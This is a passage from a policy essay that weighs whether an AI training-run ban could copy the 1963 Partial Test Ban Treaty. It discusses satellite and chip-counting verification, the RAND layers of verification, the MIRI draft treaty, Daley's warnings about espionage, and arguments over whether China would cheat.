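Large legal data centres could also hide a banned training run. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, so on the same assumptions the whole site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two days, and a tenth of it could do so in three weeks. As Epoch AI points out, one site can run many jobs at once. If a treaty allowed sites of this size for inference, satellites could confirm that the sites exist and are busy, but not that they keep to the FLOP limit. To rely on satellites alone, governments would have to limit the size of data centres rather than training runs, which would restrict inference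 too.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on the chips. They doubt that outsiders could find small secret sites, and they also argue that a rule about buildings would cover too much. They cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. Inspectors would have to visit hundreds or thousands of sites, most of which contain no AI chips and some of which run a government's classified networks.

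Chips are also easier to count at their source, because only a few companies can make advanced ones, in fewer than 20 factories. Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, states would first locate existing chips through declarations and inspections, and count new ones as they leave the factory. Security cameras would then confirm that the chips stayed where their owners had declared them. Alternatively, servers around the world could estimate a chip's rough location by exchanging signals with it, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. Governments would then need fewer inspections, but someone who extracted the chip's secret cryptographic key could fake its location.

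Satellite images show little about a site's chips, so there is a strong case for counting them, but the count would have to be nearly complete. Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The 5,000 chips in the smaller example are about 0.3 percent of that, so losing track of a small share through smuggling or careless record-keeping would be enough for a violation. China also makes its own AI chips, which foreign export records do not cover, and counting them at the factory would require the Chinese government's consent.

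Customs data and intelligence can support a rough count without anybody's permission. Inspectors, cameras and reporting chips require the monitored country's cooperation, so a treaty that used them would no longer rely on outside detection alone. Counting chips may be less intrusive than inspecting whole data centres, but it still raises the question of access, over which the 1963 talks broke down. Counting also doesn't establish how the chips are being used, so Scher and Thiergart would add checks on their use.

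### Six main layers, with satellites as a supplement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such checks might work. The RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It divides verification into confirming that declared computing is what its owner says it is and confirming that no large undeclared computing is taking place in known or hidden data centres.

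The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both jobs:

- security features built into the chips, which could keep a trustworthy record of what they run;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use at the chips;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
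- national intelligence work, including human sources, intercepted communications and hacking.

Satellite images are on a separate list of 15 supplements, as are open-source information and attempts to classify a chip's work from its power use. Baker and colleagues put a method on this list if it cannot finish any part of the job or if a determined state could clearly get around it. The list also includes inspections to find hidden data centres, because inspectors first need to know where to look. The supplements can still help. For example, a state that tries to hide a site from satellites may have to involve more contractors, any of whom might talk.

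The first three layers need years of further work, and according to the paper, a capable state could probably get around them until engineers have solved a long list of problems. The layers that depend on people could start sooner. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited more than 1,200 with contributing to its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, carefully vetted team. Such a team could do more as AI systems take over more of the research.

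Intelligence work is the only one of the six layers designed to function without the other side's cooperation. A ban limited to detectable training runs would therefore depend on spies and intercepted messages at least as much as on satellites. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence work is, and that third parties would find its results harder to verify.

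## 2023 to 2026: the arguments over copying the 1963 bargain

An AI version of the PTBT could be almost as short as the original. Each party would undertake to prohibit, prevent and not carry out any training run above a fixed number of FLOP at any place under its jurisdiction or control. Smaller runs and inference would stay legal. The treaty would provide no inspectors, so each government would watch the others with its own satellites and spies.

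No published proposal appears to take this form. Detailed proposals generally rely on access to data centres or chips, and some would require much more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes one in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies and could read their internal messages, code and records of chip use.

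The threshold would depend on how small a secret site outsiders can find. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the July 2026 paper *How to Catch a GPU*, puts the limit at roughly 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, provided nobody is actively hiding the site. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could complete a run of about 3.5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This would allow a threshold about eight times lower than if observers missed every site below 100 MW. But the paper itself treats the effect of active concealment as very uncertain. It also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so its estimate does not help with a banned run inside a known data centre.

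### Four features of the 1963 ban

Critics of nuclear comparisons often object that AI is a general-purpose technology and hard to detect. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argued that such comparisons can be useful even where they fail. If a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, knowing why is useful. The PTBT owed much of its success to four features that training runs only partly share.

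Unlike an atmospheric test, a training run does not send a signal across borders. Satellites may show that a state has the equipment for a large run, but not that the run is taking place.

An atmospheric test also produced a distinctive signal, whereas the heat from a data centre does not show whether the chips are training a model. In this respect a training run is closer to an underground test, which the treaty did not ban, so by the logic of 1963 training runs would be left out too.

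Underground testing gave both governments a legal way to keep improving their warheads, the interest they most wanted to protect. Under a ban on detectable frontier training runs, smaller runs and inference would similarly let AI companies keep improving and selling their products. The ban may not leave a comparable alternative for a government whose main aim is to have the most capable model in the world. It would block that aim unless smaller runs could eventually produce an equally capable model, in which case the ban would achieve little.

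The 1963 treaty banned the tests that produced most of the fallout that alarmed the public, but most of the harm from AI comes when somebody uses a finished model. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code to do 80 to 90 percent of the work, against about thirty targets. A ban on future large training runs would not have stopped the campaign.

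A ban on large training runs better matches fears about more powerful future systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, base their limit on the observation that more capable, and so more hazardous, models took larger runs to create. As long as that remains true, the ban would cover the systems they fear most. If it stops being true, the exemption for smaller runs becomes more dangerous than the 1963 exemption for underground tests. Underground tests produced better warheads with little fallout, whereas smaller training runs could produce the systems the ban was meant to prevent.

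### The case for starting with what outsiders can see

States have long made agreements that they check only from outside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself. Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. The same governments failed to limit military aircraft, partly because a factory that made commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers. A very large data centre is perhaps as hard to hide as a battleship, but its owner can switch it to prohibited work faster than anyone could convert an aircraft factory.

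Rivals can agree to arms control without first trusting each other. States have managed it in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to a 2021 article in War on the Rocks. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can make agreement more likely. In Vaynman's account, states that had relied on informal understandings hedge by signing lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. Washington and Beijing plausibly expect deception from each other, so by that logic they are better candidates for inspections than for a copy of the PTBT.

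*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the best historical argument for starting with a weak agreement. Baker, later the lead author of the RAND paper on six layers of verification, compared treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and later US-Russian arms limits, and test bans. The strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

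The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, and together they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record. Earlier systems did worse: the original safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the safeguards.

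Baker's finding supports starting small more strongly than it supports starting without inspectors. The weak systems came first, but they may not have led to the strong ones, and for test bans the strong system came 33 years later. Baker recommends an incomplete first system with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly, and the PTBT had no such powers or precedents.

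Inspections are also the most readily available tool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Because the obstacle is political, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international AI agency, leaves trial inspections of data centres to its fifth phase. It expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, so the gradual approach would begin among the countries that least need to check on each other.

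### What a ban on large runs would miss

Better algorithms would weaken the ban from the day it took effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a treaty banned training runs above 3×10^26 FLOP, a model just over that limit at signing could be matched legally with about 10^26 FLOP a year later and about 10^25 after three years. Some advances come all at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

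Developers can also get around the threshold through inference. Daley notes that they can add new capabilities to a reasoning model by letting it compute for longer, with no new training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, concludes that a durable halt would have to cover computing, algorithms and data together, because progress in one can offset limits on another. Research on algorithms is even harder for outsiders to observe than a training run, since a few people can do it without a large facility that needs cooling towers.

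A government might also prove a violation too late. A secret nuclear test in the 1960s gave designers information, but they still had to build the weapons. A secret training run ends with a finished model that its owner can copy at once. Daley says a system that detects the run only after this point provides information but no warning.

Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model helps to show why speed and detection matter so much. In the model, one state may arm in secret while another watches from outside. Let λ be the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit to both sides of keeping the deal, and G is how much better off the cheat is after succeeding than after being caught and punished. If cheating itself costs almost nothing, a deal without inspections can hold only if:

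[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

The left side is the cheat's potential loss, weighted by the chance of exposure, and the right side is the cheat's expected gain. Suppose λ is 10 percent. If the watcher has a 90 percent chance of detecting the effort, the deal can hold when S is at least 11 percent of G. If that chance is only 10 percent, S must be at least 53 percent of G. The model assumes that success immediately becomes public, but a state could keep a trained AI model secret, which would make the deal even harder to sustain.

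For AI, G might be enormous. Daley thinks governments would accept mutual monitoring only if neither side expected a small, temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A government that was ahead and expected this would have little reason to stop. In 1963 Khrushchev could say both sides had tested enough to go on building weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to take a similar view of AI in 2026.

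### Daley's three warnings

Daley's August 2026 essay considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size on covered chips. Undeclared or unmonitored runs above that size would be illegal. Large runs could continue, because the purpose would be to give each side warning of what the other was doing. A joint technical body would receive tamper-evident records of chip use and could ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. The PTBT required no declarations and created no such body, but Daley uses the failure of the 1963 inspection talks to explain why governments that wanted this agreement might still fail to agree on its terms.

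One reason states resist inspection is that it exposes secrets. Daley draws on Coe and Vaynman, who argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state. Britain resisted inspections between the wars because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. Khrushchev may have had a similar motive, if Ambassador Thompson was right that he wanted to hide Soviet weakness. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had dismantled its banned weapons programmes. Visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service could have helped the United States overthrow him.

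Daley also credits Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe with explaining why some technologies make this problem worse. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is fairly easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Daley puts advanced AI computing between the two. Its installations are conspicuous, but the same chips may serve research, commercial products and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company trains its models.

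Daley next warns that better monitoring can also improve spying. AI tools that can detect a banned run in a stream of data can also extract other information from it. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Governments would also have to consider what a rival with better tools could learn from the stored data in ten years.

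The last warning draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Instruments have measurable error rates, but governments decide how much risk to accept, as they did when they argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven. For a compute threshold, they would have to decide how large a secret run the system must catch, with what probability and how soon. Opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement was unverifiable.

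Coe and Vaynman count Gallagher among the scholars who see domestic politics as the most important obstacle to arms control, a view they reject. They argue that domestic hawks can block agreements only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous for the other side to accept. The 1963 talks offer evidence for both positions, since Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy, and American opponents of a full ban stressed that decoupling could hide underground tests.

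Daley's main claim is that these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of espionage. Progress in AI speeds up this cycle because it improves the analysis of monitoring data and changes what a given amount of computing can achieve.

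To slow the process, Daley would have engineers design monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying, and let the inspected side check what the monitors collected. As a Cold War precedent, American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile factory under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this could work for AI chips against a determined state. The essay also recommends joint technical trials before negotiating positions harden, as seismologists did for the CTBT, although their work took two decades.

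A ban without inspectors would avoid much of the espionage problem, but it would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents could use to argue against the ban.

### A treaty draft with a low limit and many inspectors

MIRI's draft treaty cites the PTBT but differs from it on almost every point. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit almost 300 times lower than the one observers could enforce if they found only sites above 100 MW. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so the draft separately caps further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP.

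Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Because algorithms keep improving, the draft also restricts research, and governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would give up the American lead, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

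Their main test-ban precedent for a numerical limit is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and they mention the PTBT there only in a footnote. They return to the PTBT when discussing how to phase in the rules. Countries might declare and centralise sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. The draft comes closest to copying the 1963 bargain by starting with what is easiest to find. But its stages last weeks, whereas governments took 11 years after the PTBT to agree a limit on the size of underground tests. The drafters also warn that stages would give cheats more time to hide chips.

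Any ban that relied on satellites would need rules against interfering with them or hiding activity from them. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In their data, all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as satellites, and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. But the data do not include every such clause. Among multilateral treaties, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe prohibited both interference and concealment, and the CTBT forbids interference.

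A US-Chinese ban could copy the clauses from two-party treaties, perhaps with a promise not to cover up cooling equipment, and a worldwide ban could borrow the CTBT's. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a worldwide AI treaty to protect national technical means, but they would not rely on outside observation alone and also propose continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud computing, with on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

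### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, oppose any AI arms control treaty with China. They argue that China would cheat while American law held US companies to the rules. They also say that China is behind in advanced models and chips, and would therefore gain from slowing everyone else down. They consider verification almost impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any visible change for an inspector to find. (Claude wrote most of the part of the article that contains this claim, as the authors disclose.)

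In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a global action plan for AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg regard this as a bid to set the rules. They say the proposals consist of international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and they mention no limit on training runs.

The best reply to the charge of cheating is that arms control does not depend on honesty. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why rivals fail to agree, because enough monitoring would expose a cheat in time for the other side to respond. The record of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems, as Baker describes it, supports their argument. The PTBT's record also supports it in one respect, since the known Soviet violations were leaks from underground tests, not secret atmospheric tests.

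This reply works much better for a treaty with inspectors. Under a copy of the 1963 bargain, China or the United States could carry out a banned run inside a legal data centre, and outsiders might never know. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them, has a similar weakness. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. They recommend stricter enforcement, but a government that cannot track its own exports would have trouble making either the treaty or the chip controls work.

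Their argument about who is ahead applies even if both countries obey a ban on the largest runs, because the ban would probably disadvantage the United States more than China. The 1963 treaty was also uneven, but Khrushchev had his own reasons for wanting it. An American president would need comparable reasons to accept a ban that suited China better.
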